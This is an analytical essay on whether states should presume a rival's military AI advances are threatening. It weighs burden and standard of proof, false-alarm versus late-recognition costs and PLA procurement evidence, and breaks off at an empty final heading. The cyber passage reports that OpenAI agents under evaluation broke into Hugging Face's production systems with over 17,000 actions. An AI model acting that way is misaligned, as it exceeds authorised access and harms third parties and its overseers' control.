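# Presuming that a rival's advances in military AI are threatening: the burden of proof in threat assessment

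## What it means to presume a threat

Governments have to judge one another's weapons programmes before they know what the weapons will do or what their owners want them for. These judgements, called threat assessments, estimate how much harm another state could do and how much it would be willing to do. When assessors lack evidence, they need a default conclusion. If they presume a threat, they treat a rival's advance as threatening until someone provides enough evidence that it is harmless.

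Judging whether an advance is threatening is harder for artificial intelligence than for missiles or warships, because much of the technology comes from civilian laboratories and outsiders can seldom tell what it is for. Supporters of the presumption worry about late recognition, in which a state treats an advance as harmless until it is too late for an easy response. Critics worry that a false alarm may provoke the rival, and that the state may never find out it was wrong. Most of the recent argument is about the United States and China.

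### A robot on a test range

On 3 December 2026 the military channel of CCTV, China's state broadcaster, showed a human-sized robot in a helmet and body armour crawling, laying a dummy demolition charge and guiding three four-legged robots. Noude (2026) reports in *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* that Norinco, a state-owned arms group, designed the human-sized robot. Park (2026), in *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업*, a Korean report on the same footage, mentions prototypes for military engineering, reconnaissance, and defence against chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Park had no information on whether any combat unit had received the robot or how the army planned to use it.

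An analyst who has to write about that footage by the next morning can consult published evidence. *From dance floor to war* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and official publications. It reports that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, the leading research institution of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), modelled six robots and troops assaulting a building together, with equipment the researchers expected within five to ten years. The PLA tried to buy a humanoid robot in May 2025, and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label the camera, radar and motion data that humanoids need for training. Its Eastern Theater Command also released an AI-generated montage of robots overwhelming Taiwan's defences.

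The same evidence includes reasons for calm. Reuters found no evidence that any operational unit had an armed humanoid, and could not establish whether anyone had filled the tenders. The robots use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Reuters that he did not see them as practical battlefield systems at present, but that they could be in five to ten years. The analyst therefore knows that parts of the Chinese military want such robots, and roughly how poor the robots still are, but has yet to judge whether this amounts to a threat.

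### Military AI and its civilian roots

Humanoid robots are an eye-catching but small part of military AI. Target recognition, in which software picks out vehicles or people in sensor images, is already in use in Ukraine. Milley and Schmidt (2024), in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, describe drones there that use AI to avoid obstacles and identify potential targets, and models that help predict where to strike. In testimony on China's programmes, Cheung (2025) lists drone swarms, robotic infantry, uncrewed undersea vehicles and decision-support systems, which help commanders understand a battle and decide what to do. Cheung expects these technologies to speed up coordination and reduce reliance on human oversight, but also sees obstacles. The PLA's centralised command may slow the move to fully autonomous warfare, and in early 2025 Chinese robot makers still depended on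 foreign actuators and AI processors.

In cyber operations, AI systems find and exploit weaknesses in an opponent's computers, and a civilian product is very hard to tell from a weapon. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, describes one case in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). During an evaluation, a swarm of agents from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and for several days OpenAI did not realise they were its own.

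Such technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* treats AI as a general-purpose capability that is entering cyber operations and military decision-making, among many other areas. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI singles out three abilities of general models that matter to states: speeding up scientific discovery, planning in complex strategic competition, and tracking events. A model that helps a shipping firm plan its routes could presumably help an army with its supplies.

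This creates a problem for the presumption, because if possible military use is enough to trigger it, nearly every advance in AI will. Chinese firms shipped about 95% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to a BofA Global Research figure cited by Reuters, and the PLA can draw on that industry. By this standard, every improvement in a dancing robot's balance is a military advance. Military research also feeds into civilian products. Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer, based its best-selling robot dog on innovations that the US military had paid for.

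### Capability, intent and the missing term

Defence analysts commonly split a threat into two parts. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the habit to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as a formula:

Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent, so if either is zero, the perceived threat is zero, however large the other is. Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted states to hand their weapons over to the United Nations, which would have reduced capability. As Greenhough observes, the Cold War threat instead went away with the Soviet Union, through a change in intent. The formula describes the threat an observer perceives, and both capability and intent are the observer's own estimates.

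Suppose, for illustration, that each term in the formula runs from 0 to 1, and that analysts put the Norinco robot's capability at 0.2 but know almost nothing about intent. If they guess 0.1 for intent, the perceived threat is 0.02. If they presume the worst and use 1, it is 0.2, ten times as high for the same robot and the same footage. With intent fixed at 1, the perceived threat equals the capability estimate, so each laboratory gain counts in full and no sign of restraint from the rival can lower the figure.

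Analysts can presume the capability term in the same way, by treating a staged demonstration as a fielded weapon. If they presume both terms, the result is 1 before anyone has observed anything.

A subtler way to supply the missing term is to infer intent from capability, on the reasoning that a rival that builds a weapon must mean to use it. Yarhi-Milo (2013) examines this idea as the capabilities thesis, alongside rival accounts of how states judge one another's intentions. Applied to the formula, this inference counts capability twice. If estimated intent rises in proportion to estimated capability, their product grows with the square of capability, and a robot that becomes twice as good looks four times as threatening. The inference still has some merit, because states usually have a reason for spending money on weapons, and intentions can change in a week while arsenals take years. But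 an army may build a weapon to deter or defend, and the formula has no separate term for those purposes.

### Prepare, believe, act

People who say that a government should "assume the worst" may mean any of three things, and the debate often runs them together.

They may mean that it should prepare. Worst-case planning is preparing for the most harmful possibility without asserting that it is likely. Lin (2012) reports that many intelligence analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know the outer limits of the harm they could face. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the American research institute RAND, asks which "no regret" investments would pay off whether or not a new risk materialises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants work through the implications of an invented AI crisis under a simulated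 National Security Advisor. Easterly wants a weekly council of officials and AI companies to identify the "most dangerous plausible story" behind the latest signals, including intelligence on Chinese capabilities, and to record the evidence for and against it. She says explicitly that none of this requires believing that catastrophe is likely.

They may also mean that the government should believe the worst, which is a claim about probability and needs evidence like any other. Coverage of the robot case shows how a possible threat can be presented as a probable one. Reuters found research, tenders and plans, but no armed humanoid in any operational unit. The American outlet The Daily Wire reported the same findings under the headline *China Readies Vast Army Of Humanoid Military Robots*, although the article's author, Virginia Kruta, wrote more cautiously that a combat role "may" be coming.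 The headline is a minor example of threat inflation, which means presenting a threat as greater than the available evidence supports.

People who say a rival's advances should be presumed threatening may mean that the government should act against the rival as if the worst were true. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, for instance, calls for more cyberattack capability and closer surveillance of adversaries' AI programmes.

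The claim that a threat is probable and the claim that it warrants action need separate defences. Someone may favour acting against a threat they think improbable because the harm would be so great; the precautionary principle in environmental policy rests on similar reasoning. They may also oppose acting against a probable threat because the action would make matters worse. Military staffs have long assigned these two judgements to different people. The CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* cites the doctrine that the commander, not the intelligence officer, decides what to do about an enemy's capabilities.

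The distinction is less clear to foreign observers than it is in theory, though. In 2025 the US Army launched a competition to develop "militarized humanoid capabilities", with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. The Army may see this as preparation, but a Chinese analyst who presumes a threat would count it as a capability and assume hostile intent. This can lead to a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe.

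### Who has to prove what

Courts also have to decide on incomplete evidence, and they distinguish two rules that the debate on threats tends to blur. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence, and whoever bears it loses if nobody produces any. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to change the conclusion. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor bears the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is a very high standard. In most civil suits, the claimant bears the burden but need only show that the claim is more likely true than false.

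Under a presumption of threat, the burden of proof falls on the rival, or on any official at home who wants to argue that the advance is harmless. The strength of the presumption depends on how much evidence is needed to overturn it. If fairly modest evidence is enough, the presumption is little more than a starting point for discussion, but if certainty is required, the question is in effect already decided. American export licensing rules contain a written version, the presumption of denial, under which officials refuse an application unless the applicant overcomes that default.

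Analysts can reverse the burden of proof as an exercise. NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University, suggests "making the case" that an opposing state has no aggressive intentions and asking what evidence supports it. For Iran, the evidence in 2016 included that it had started no war since its 1979 revolution and had shown restraint under provocation. If analysts find no such evidence, the rival may well be dangerous, but it may also be that nobody has collected evidence of that kind.

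Threat assessment differs from a trial in several ways. The government that makes the accusation also decides the case, and it has a stake in the outcome. Both sides keep much of the evidence secret, so the accused cannot answer the case against it, and it may have sound military reasons for not opening its own files. An American jury may not treat a defendant's silence at trial as evidence of guilt, but under a presumption of threat, a government's silence leaves its rival's presumption in place. This applies to both China's defence ministry, which did not answer Reuters' questions about humanoids, and the Pentagon, which did not comment either. The accused can also retaliate, which no defendant can lawfully do. Finally, a trial concerns something that has already happened, while the analyst is asking about a decision that Beijing may not yet have made.

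### Two positions

Despite its title, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues for preparing for the worst rather than presuming it. Chorev and Predd cite surprises such as the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In each case, they write, policymakers could foresee many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take. AI could be even more disruptive, especially if companies reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Chorev and Predd hold that nobody can know how AI will develop or transform national security, and they call for "humility and caution" in choosing a strategy. They want leaders to be ready to adapt whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology.

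The paper is about AI disruption in general, from lost jobs to an engineered pandemic, and the race between American and Chinese companies is one part of that. It does not claim that the worst is likely, or that a Chinese advance is hostile until China shows otherwise, so citing its title does not support presuming a Chinese threat. Still, the steps it wants Washington to identify are meant both to reduce risk and to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", and to Beijing the second aim will look like more than contingency planning.

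The opposing case comes from Xie Hui, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, the think tank of the Chinese foreign ministry. Xie (2026), in *中国AI威胁论* ("The China AI threat theory"), replies to the Reuters investigation and to Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who had said that a Chinese lead in AI could endanger US security. Xie grants that AI is plainly dual-use and that its military applications carry real risks, but objects to inferring "China is a threat" from "may have military uses", and then concluding that Chinese technology must be restricted. Xie writes that a research project must go through reliability testing, a settled design, integration with other systems and actual deployment before it becomes a mature capability, and that even a mature capability would not reveal an intention to go to war. Xie also argues that if military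 potential is enough to establish a threat, progress in any strategically valuable field can become a security matter.

Xie's argument is consistent with Singer's formula, since it asks for evidence on both terms, but it is weaker as a reply to Reuters. The investigation relied on more than possible use. It cited a PLA Daily article on humanoids moving "from supporting combat toward primary combat", a military university's contest in simulated infiltration behind enemy lines, and the Taiwan montage. Xie mentions reconnaissance, transport and work in dangerous places, but does not address the rest. Those documents are evidence of military purpose, though they do not prove a plan to attack.

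Xie also accuses Americans of a double standard for describing their own military AI as innovation and China's as expansion, and asks whether risk should be judged by how a technology is used or by who holds it. Under Singer's formula the holder does matter, because two states with identical robots can have different intentions and so pose different threats. Xie's charge holds when the difference in intent is itself only presumed, because identical robots are then rated as different threats without any observation to justify the difference.

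Xie's essay puts the burden of proof on the accuser but never sets a standard of proof. It lists the stages a technology must pass through without saying at which stage a neighbour could reasonably start to worry. If that stage is deployment, Taiwan would have its proof only once the robots were in service, when the five to ten years in which it might have prepared had already passed.

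## How the costs of false alarms and late recognition set the standard of proof

Xie's essay does not set a standard of proof. A government that wanted to set one could start by comparing the harm from false alarms with the harm from late recognition. If it raises a false alarm, treating an advance as a threat when it is not one, it loses money and trade and may sour relations with the rival. Recognizing a real threat too late may do much more harm. The more the harm from late recognition exceeds the harm from a false alarm, the less evidence the government should demand before it acts.

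### The action threshold

Suppose a state must either act against an advance now or leave it alone for good. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. The cost of a false alarm, F, is how much worse off the state is for having acted if the advance is harmless. The cost of late recognition, L, is how much worse off it is for having left the advance alone if the threat is real.

If the state acts, it wastes F with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p)F on average. If it waits, it loses L with probability p, so waiting costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when

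pL > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold: the probability of a real threat above which acting costs less, on average, than waiting. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, if late recognition costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, and 20% if it costs four times as much.

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, a claim should be accepted when its probability is above 50%, which is the civil courts' standard of "more likely true than false." Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as the worse error. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read that as making a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability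 of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

L is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm that early action would have prevented, minus the cost of that action. If an export ban would delay a Chinese programme by six months and do nothing else, L is the value of that delay. Anyone who includes the loss of Taiwan in L must believe that the ban would save Taiwan.

### One indicator, worked through

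Assessors also need to know how far a piece of evidence should move their estimate, which they can work out with Bayes' rule. In an invented example, 50 out of 1,000 advances of a certain kind are real threats and 950 are harmless, so before seeing any evidence an analyst puts the probability of a threat at 5%, called the prior. The analyst then looks for an indicator, such as a combat unit training with the new system, that appears in 90% of real threats and 20% of harmless cases.

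The indicator will therefore appear in 45 of the real threats and 190 of the harmless cases. If an analyst sees it, the probability of a real threat rises to about 19% (45 of 235). The indicator will be missing from 5 real threats and 760 harmless cases, so an analyst who looks for it and doesn't find it should lower the probability to about 0.7% (5 of 765).

| | Probability of a real threat | L = 20 × F (threshold 4.8%) | L = 4 × F (threshold 20%) |
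|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 5% | act | wait |
| Indicator seen | about 19% | act | wait |
| Indicator missing | about 0.7% | wait | wait |

At the lower threshold, the state presumes a threat and acts before any evidence arrives, but failing to find the indicator rebuts that presumption. At the higher threshold, even seeing the indicator is not quite enough to justify action, although it is four and a half times as common among real threats as among harmless cases.

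Now suppose the rival hides its preparations so well that the indicator appears in only 20% of real threats, the same rate as in harmless cases. The probability of a threat then stays at 5% whether or not analysts see the indicator, so a state with the lower threshold will keep acting either way. Slightly weaker concealment is enough to produce this result. If the indicator appears in fewer than 24% of real threats, its absence no longer brings the probability below 4.8%.

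The prior matters as much as the costs. An analyst with a prior of 4% would wait for the indicator before acting. One with a prior of 50% would still put the probability at 11% after failing to find the indicator, and would act anyway under the lower threshold. Two governments could therefore agree on the costs and the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions. Nobody has 1,000 comparable AI advances to count, so the priors in real disputes are largely judgement. The arithmetic can still show what someone must believe about the costs and the prior to hold their position.

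### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 CIA officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar a few weeks before the September attacks. In the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reads his book's account of Cheney's response. If there was a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida build a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was "not about our analysis". Suskind says this separated analysis from action, which American foreign policy had largely kept together.

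A threshold of one percent is correct if late recognition costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, and a nuclear explosion in a city would surely cost more than 99 times as much as questioning a few scientists. But Cheney's rule goes further than a low threshold, because it treats the threat as certain. This sets p at 1, so the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p)F, is zero however large F is. The rule therefore supports an invasion as readily as it supports questioning scientists.

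Jeremy Waldron raises the same problem in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, his 2008 London Review of Books review of a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argues that the doctrine takes too little account of the downsides of the response. In his example from 2003, American authorities suspected al-Qaida of hiding the coordinates of targets inside electronic images. Large numbers of soldiers repeatedly entered Grand Central Station in New York and the public alert level kept rising, but the suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded.

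Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not react to every one percent threat as if it were certain. No government could, and one that acted on a hundred unrelated threats of one percent each would on average be wrong 99 times. Officials who hold such a doctrine have to choose which remote dangers to act on, but it gives them no basis for choosing.

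### Precaution, weak and strong

Sunstein treats Cheney's rule as one of a family of precautionary principles, most of which come from environmental and health regulation. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) arranges them from weak to strong. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, a weak version, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak versions. They put the action threshold below 100%, and the Rio wording still takes costs into account.

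Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof to those who propose an activity. In the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote that the proponent, rather than the public, should bear it. Sunstein also cites the legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose strictest version would prohibit any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". Applied to a rival's AI programme, this rule would presume a threat unless it was nearly certain that the programme posed none.

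Sunstein rejects the strong form because it "leads in no direction at all". Precaution against one risk usually creates or increases another, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Longer testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones. US Navy exercises, another of his examples, may harm marine mammals, but suspending them may leave the fleet less prepared. He argues that people find the principle workable because they look at only one of the risks.

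A government that presumes a rival's AI is threatening protects itself against surprise, but it may provoke the rival, and it spends money it could have used against other dangers. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* argues that the United States already applies a version of the precautionary principle to national security, and that spending on unlikely worst cases takes resources from more probable dangers and leaves Americans less safe. But some attacks may be unlikely because the United States spends so much on deterring them.

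Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle by arguing that shifting the burden of proof makes firms research the risks of what they sell. This is a good reason to put the burden on a chemical company, which knows its product better than anyone else and needs the regulator's permission to sell it. The argument is weaker for a foreign army, which does not need its opponent's permission to build a weapon. The research that would reassure the opponent may also show how to defeat the weapon.

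### Iraq as a precautionary war

Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, argue that the Bush administration adopted a strong precautionary principle in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, which called for action against emerging threats before they had fully formed. They compare George W. Bush's warning against waiting for threats to materialise with a remark by the European Union's environment commissioner that people who smell smoke do not wait for the house to burn down. Bush and the commissioner were political opponents on precaution, and the Bush official in charge of regulatory policy compared the precautionary principle to a unicorn.

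The administration also moved the burden of proof. In December 2002 the White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said, "The burden of proof lies with Saddam Hussein." Stern and Wiener observe that Saddam could hardly have discharged it. If he had handed over some weapons, Washington would have suspected him of hiding others, and when he said he had none, he seemed to be stonewalling. American intelligence agencies were unpersuaded even when inspectors found nothing. Iraq was like the rival in the worked example whose indicator is equally common in both cases, except that here the observer had decided in advance to read every result the same way.

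Stern and Wiener do not think a low probability justifies ignoring a threat. A one percent chance each year of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. But that figure corresponds to pL only if the war would have removed the danger entirely, and a government also has to estimate F.

Before the invasion of Iraq, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that a war would cost between $99 billion over a decade, if it was short and favourable, and about $1.9 trillion, if it was long and unfavourable. These figures, which Stern and Wiener reproduce, don't count the dead. Suppose, for illustration, that late recognition would have cost twenty times the lower figure. The probability of Iraqi weapons needed to justify invading would then have been 4.8% if the war went well and about 49% if it went badly. The administration could therefore have estimated that probability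 correctly and still made the wrong decision because it misjudged how the war would go.

This supports one of Stern and Wiener's main conclusions, that showing that a threat is real is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify acting. Even if Iraq had possessed the weapons, the months of build-up before the invasion would have given it time to hide them, and terrorists might have acquired them in the disorder afterwards. Iraqi authorities did report the theft of 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had placed under seal. In a case like that, L could be very small or even negative, because early action makes the real threat worse.

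Stern and Wiener allow that even a low probability might have justified the invasion beforehand, because the war was forecast to be cheap. They doubt that anyone did the calculation carefully. They propose that a White House office review such decisions, much as another White House office already reviews environmental rules, and weigh the threat removed and any side benefits against the costs and the new risks. Their figures are of little use for judging policy toward China, because most of the measures Washington might take against Chinese AI would cost far less than an invasion, and a war with China could cost far more than the one in Iraq.

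### Smaller steps, and time to look

The threshold formula assumes a single choice between acting and not acting, but governments have many possible responses. Sunstein suggests matching the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might support further research, somewhat stronger evidence might support public disclosure, and even stronger evidence might support regulatory controls.

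Each response then has its own costs and its own threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hiring extra analysts costs 1 unit if the rival is harmless and saves 49 if it is not, which gives a threshold of 2%. Export controls that cost 10 and save 40 have a threshold of 20%, and sabotage that costs 100 and saves 100 has a threshold of 50%. If the prior probability of a threat is 5%, the state should hire the analysts and do nothing else. One response can also change the threshold for another. If the analysts hired as a precaution are good, the threshold for sabotage rises, because the state will recognise a real threat sooner and lose less by holding back.

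*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government write such plans in advance, with "red-lines" or "triggers" that would start an emergency response. It dealt with AI systems escaping human control, foreign theft of a powerful model and the use of AI to make biological weapons, rather than with a rival's military, but officials could write triggers for that too. Its scenarios were based on "plausibility, not certainty", which is a reasonable standard for writing a plan but far too low for carrying out an attack.

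The formula also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, and adding it changes the result of the worked example. If late recognition costs 20 units and a false alarm costs 1, a state that acts at once on all 1,000 advances loses 950 units, all from false alarms. A state that never acts loses 1,000. A state that waits, and acts only if the indicator appears, loses 290, of which 190 come from false alarms and 100 from the five real threats it misses.

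The presumption was therefore the right policy only because the state had to choose immediately. If it can look first, it saves 660 units compared with acting at once. In the 45 real cases where the state then acts later than it could have, the delay also has a cost, but this would have to be nearly 15 units per case, almost three-quarters of the full cost of late recognition, to cancel the saving. At the higher threshold the indicator has no value, because the state would wait whether or not it appeared.

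Stern and Wiener apply the same test to analysis, arguing that a government should do more of it as long as the improvement in the decision outweighs the delay. They note that the American and British governments had time for more analysis before invading Iraq, since they spent months on diplomacy.

AI may leave governments less time to gather evidence before acting. The Federation of American Scientists borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the problem that AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may commit themselves to weak or misdirected measures if they act too early, or face risks that are hard to reverse if they wait too long. The Federation is writing about general-purpose AI, but the problem is similar for a rival's military systems. If a capability goes from laboratory to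 use within months, a delay of a few months may do nearly as much harm as never acting, which would remove the advantage of gathering evidence first.

How much this matters depends on the system. A state that expects humanoid soldiers in five to ten years loses little by watching them for another year, but software that breaks into computer networks can do damage as soon as it works. Early evidence about AI is also often poor because, as the Federation notes, a jump in benchmark scores may not carry over to reliable performance in the field. Rapid development therefore makes waiting more dangerous, but it doesn't make a hasty judgement more accurate. The Federation wants policymakers to ask, among other questions, whether anyone can collect the evidence faster. A government that can do so has less need to presume a threat.

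### Losses that cannot be recovered

A defender of the presumption can accept this arithmetic and still object to relying on averages, because no government lives through 1,000 cases. A state that overspends because of a false alarm can make up the money in later budgets, but a state that has lost a war, or whose nuclear deterrent no longer works, may never recover its position.

This is the best argument for the presumption, and ordinary behaviour supports it. Sunstein observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a one percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average, so they are paying for insurance. Stern and Wiener likewise accept that a calculation should add a "catastrophe premium" when many people might die at once. In the formula, such a premium raises L and lowers the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

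The premium must have a limit, however. If L were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and a government would have to act against every imaginable danger. Calling a loss irreversible is not enough to justify the premium either. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. It distinguishes two more useful meanings. One refers to losses of a distinctive or even unique kind, which is what the defender has in mind, and the other to the value of keeping one's options open.

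The second meaning often counts against drastic action. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle under which people pay a premium to preserve the status quo and their own flexibility while they gather information. If a threat turns out to be imaginary, a government can dismiss extra analysts or stop buying air defences, but it cannot undo a preventive attack. Such an attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, when no attack by the rival is imminent.

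Supporters of preventive attack reply that waiting also removes options. Before the Iraq war, the analyst Kenneth Pollack described the choice as war now, "when the costs may be significant", or war later, when they might be unimaginable. Stern and Wiener answer that this reasoning would justify attacking countries that cannot currently strike, based on a guess about their future plans. Pollack also assumes that the later war would happen, but the threat assessment should estimate how likely that war is.

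The argument from irrecoverable loss is weakest when a false alarm could lead to a war. Deaths in such a war are as irreversible as deaths in a war that began with late recognition, so the catastrophe premium applies to both costs. If it multiplies F and L by the same amount, the threshold does not change. For example, if Taiwan responded to the footage of Norinco's robot by buying more air defences and the robot came to nothing, Taiwan would have wasted some money. If Taiwan bombed the factory instead, it might start the war it was trying to avoid.

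## What can be observed of a rival's military AI

Analysts work mostly from papers, tenders, staged demonstrations and benchmark scores, and learn more from these about what a rival wants than about what its soldiers can do. An indicator as reliable as the one in the worked example would resolve many arguments about military AI, but nobody seems to have measured how reliable the real indicators are.

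### From a laboratory to a combat unit

As Xie noted, a new technology must pass through several stages before an army can use it in combat. Outsiders see the early stages best because researchers publish their work and armies advertise contracts to attract bidders.

| Stage | What outsiders can see | Why the next stage may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Research result | Papers, patents, conference programmes | It works only in simulation, or nobody pays for a prototype |
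| Prototype | Trade shows, brochures, state television | It is too fragile, expensive or power-hungry |
| Procurement | Tenders and contract awards | The supplier fails to deliver, or the army wanted only a trial |
| Integration with existing forces | Very little, apart from some doctrine and requests for networking software | It cannot exchange data with older equipment |
| Training | Exercises, official images, encounters with foreign forces | It works only in rehearsed drills |
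| Fielded use | Deployments, combat, traces of cyber intrusions | (last stage) |

Analysts can only guess how often each stage leads to the next. As an illustration, if every step succeeded half the time, about 3% of research results and 12.5% of the systems an army has begun to buy would reach fielded use. If every step succeeded 80% of the time, the figures would be 33% and 51%. An analyst who reads a tender and writes about a coming capability is assuming odds closer to the second pair of figures, often without saying so.

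The time between stages varies as well. Two Chinese companies flew prototypes of sixth-generation combat aircraft in December 2024. The Pentagon expects such aircraft to be operational by 2035, according to its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025). Software can move much faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that by March, a military unit in Anhui province was asking suppliers for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek's models and offer "intelligent attack". The unit did not need to wait for a military prototype because anyone could download the model.

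### Research papers

A military research paper shows that someone had the time and money to study a problem. The typical false positive is a study whose results are never tested outside a simulator. The building-assault study from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), for instance, did not specify what weapons the robots would carry or how they would deal with civilians. An army would have to settle both questions before using the robots.

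Analysts who rely on papers miss classified work and much of what companies do, but they can sometimes learn about methods. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence.

### What the army asks for

Procurement notices are better evidence than papers because the buyer has set aside money. The largest study of them, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The team used keyword searches and a language model to select these from a larger set, had a language model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking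 the Chinese originals. Their first report covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly leaves robots and vehicles for later.

The PLA's requests are often very specific. One is for a system that can control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others are for tools to find American naval forces on and under the sea. Most have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none is for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think that many are trial purchases and that the PLA may have low expectations of any single project.

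The typical false positive here is a request that produces nothing. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the notices do not show whether a working system resulted or whether any unit adopted it. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* describes a November 2024 PLA tender for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled it. The count of 9,000 also uses a broad definition of "AI-related" that includes virtual reality, data management and smart manufacturing. The CSET team included some requests for cyber tools without being sure that they involved AI. The dataset leaves out classified purchases, which presumably include some of the most dangerous systems. Outside researchers will find the work hard to check because the notices are no longer online and the team withheld references to individual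 documents.

Contract awards come one step later in procurement. In September 2025 CSET published a study of 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. Only 338 of the 1,560 winning organisations had won more than one contract, which is consistent with an army trying many things. State-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the PLA took eleven of the top fifteen places. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were firms that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010.

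Dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests shows that about a third of the requests led to a contract only if each award corresponds to one of those requests. Even then, a signed contract does not mean that a system was delivered. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that defence companies have won contracts to develop AI tools for the PLA, but this does not establish how well the tools work.

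Tenders are therefore weak evidence of capability but fairly good evidence of purpose. Xie objects to inferring a threat from possible military use, but this objection is weaker when the PLA requests software to find American submarines. The tender still doesn't show whether the PLA wants the software for attack or defence.

### Chips

Advanced chips are a rough measure of how much computing a military wants to do. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that the data company WireScreen found 540 requests for specific chip models in more than 3,800 Chinese military tenders from 2019 to 2025. Nearly half were for Nvidia's export-controlled A100 and A800. One signals intelligence unit in Nanjing added four Nvidia workstations to a construction contract.

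The records do not show whether the controlled chips arrived, and a request for chips does not establish that a weapon exists. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to help model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. This is plainly military research, but building a missile that uses the results would take much more work. Sixteen is also a tiny number compared with the roughly 50,000 chips of the same Hopper generation that the Pentagon estimates DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled.

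An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relies on a few dozen second-hand processors when China has plenty of its own. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying this, because it wants to sell chips to China. But even McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter restrictions and have found hundreds of requests for American hardware, say they cannot assess how much of it the PLA uses. Someone who counts only the army's own purchases will miss Chinese-made chips and the chips on which civilian companies trained models that the army later downloads. They will also miss rented computing, such as the 10 million core-hours that one unit sought on a supplier's supercomputer in July 2024.

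### Parades, exercises and combat

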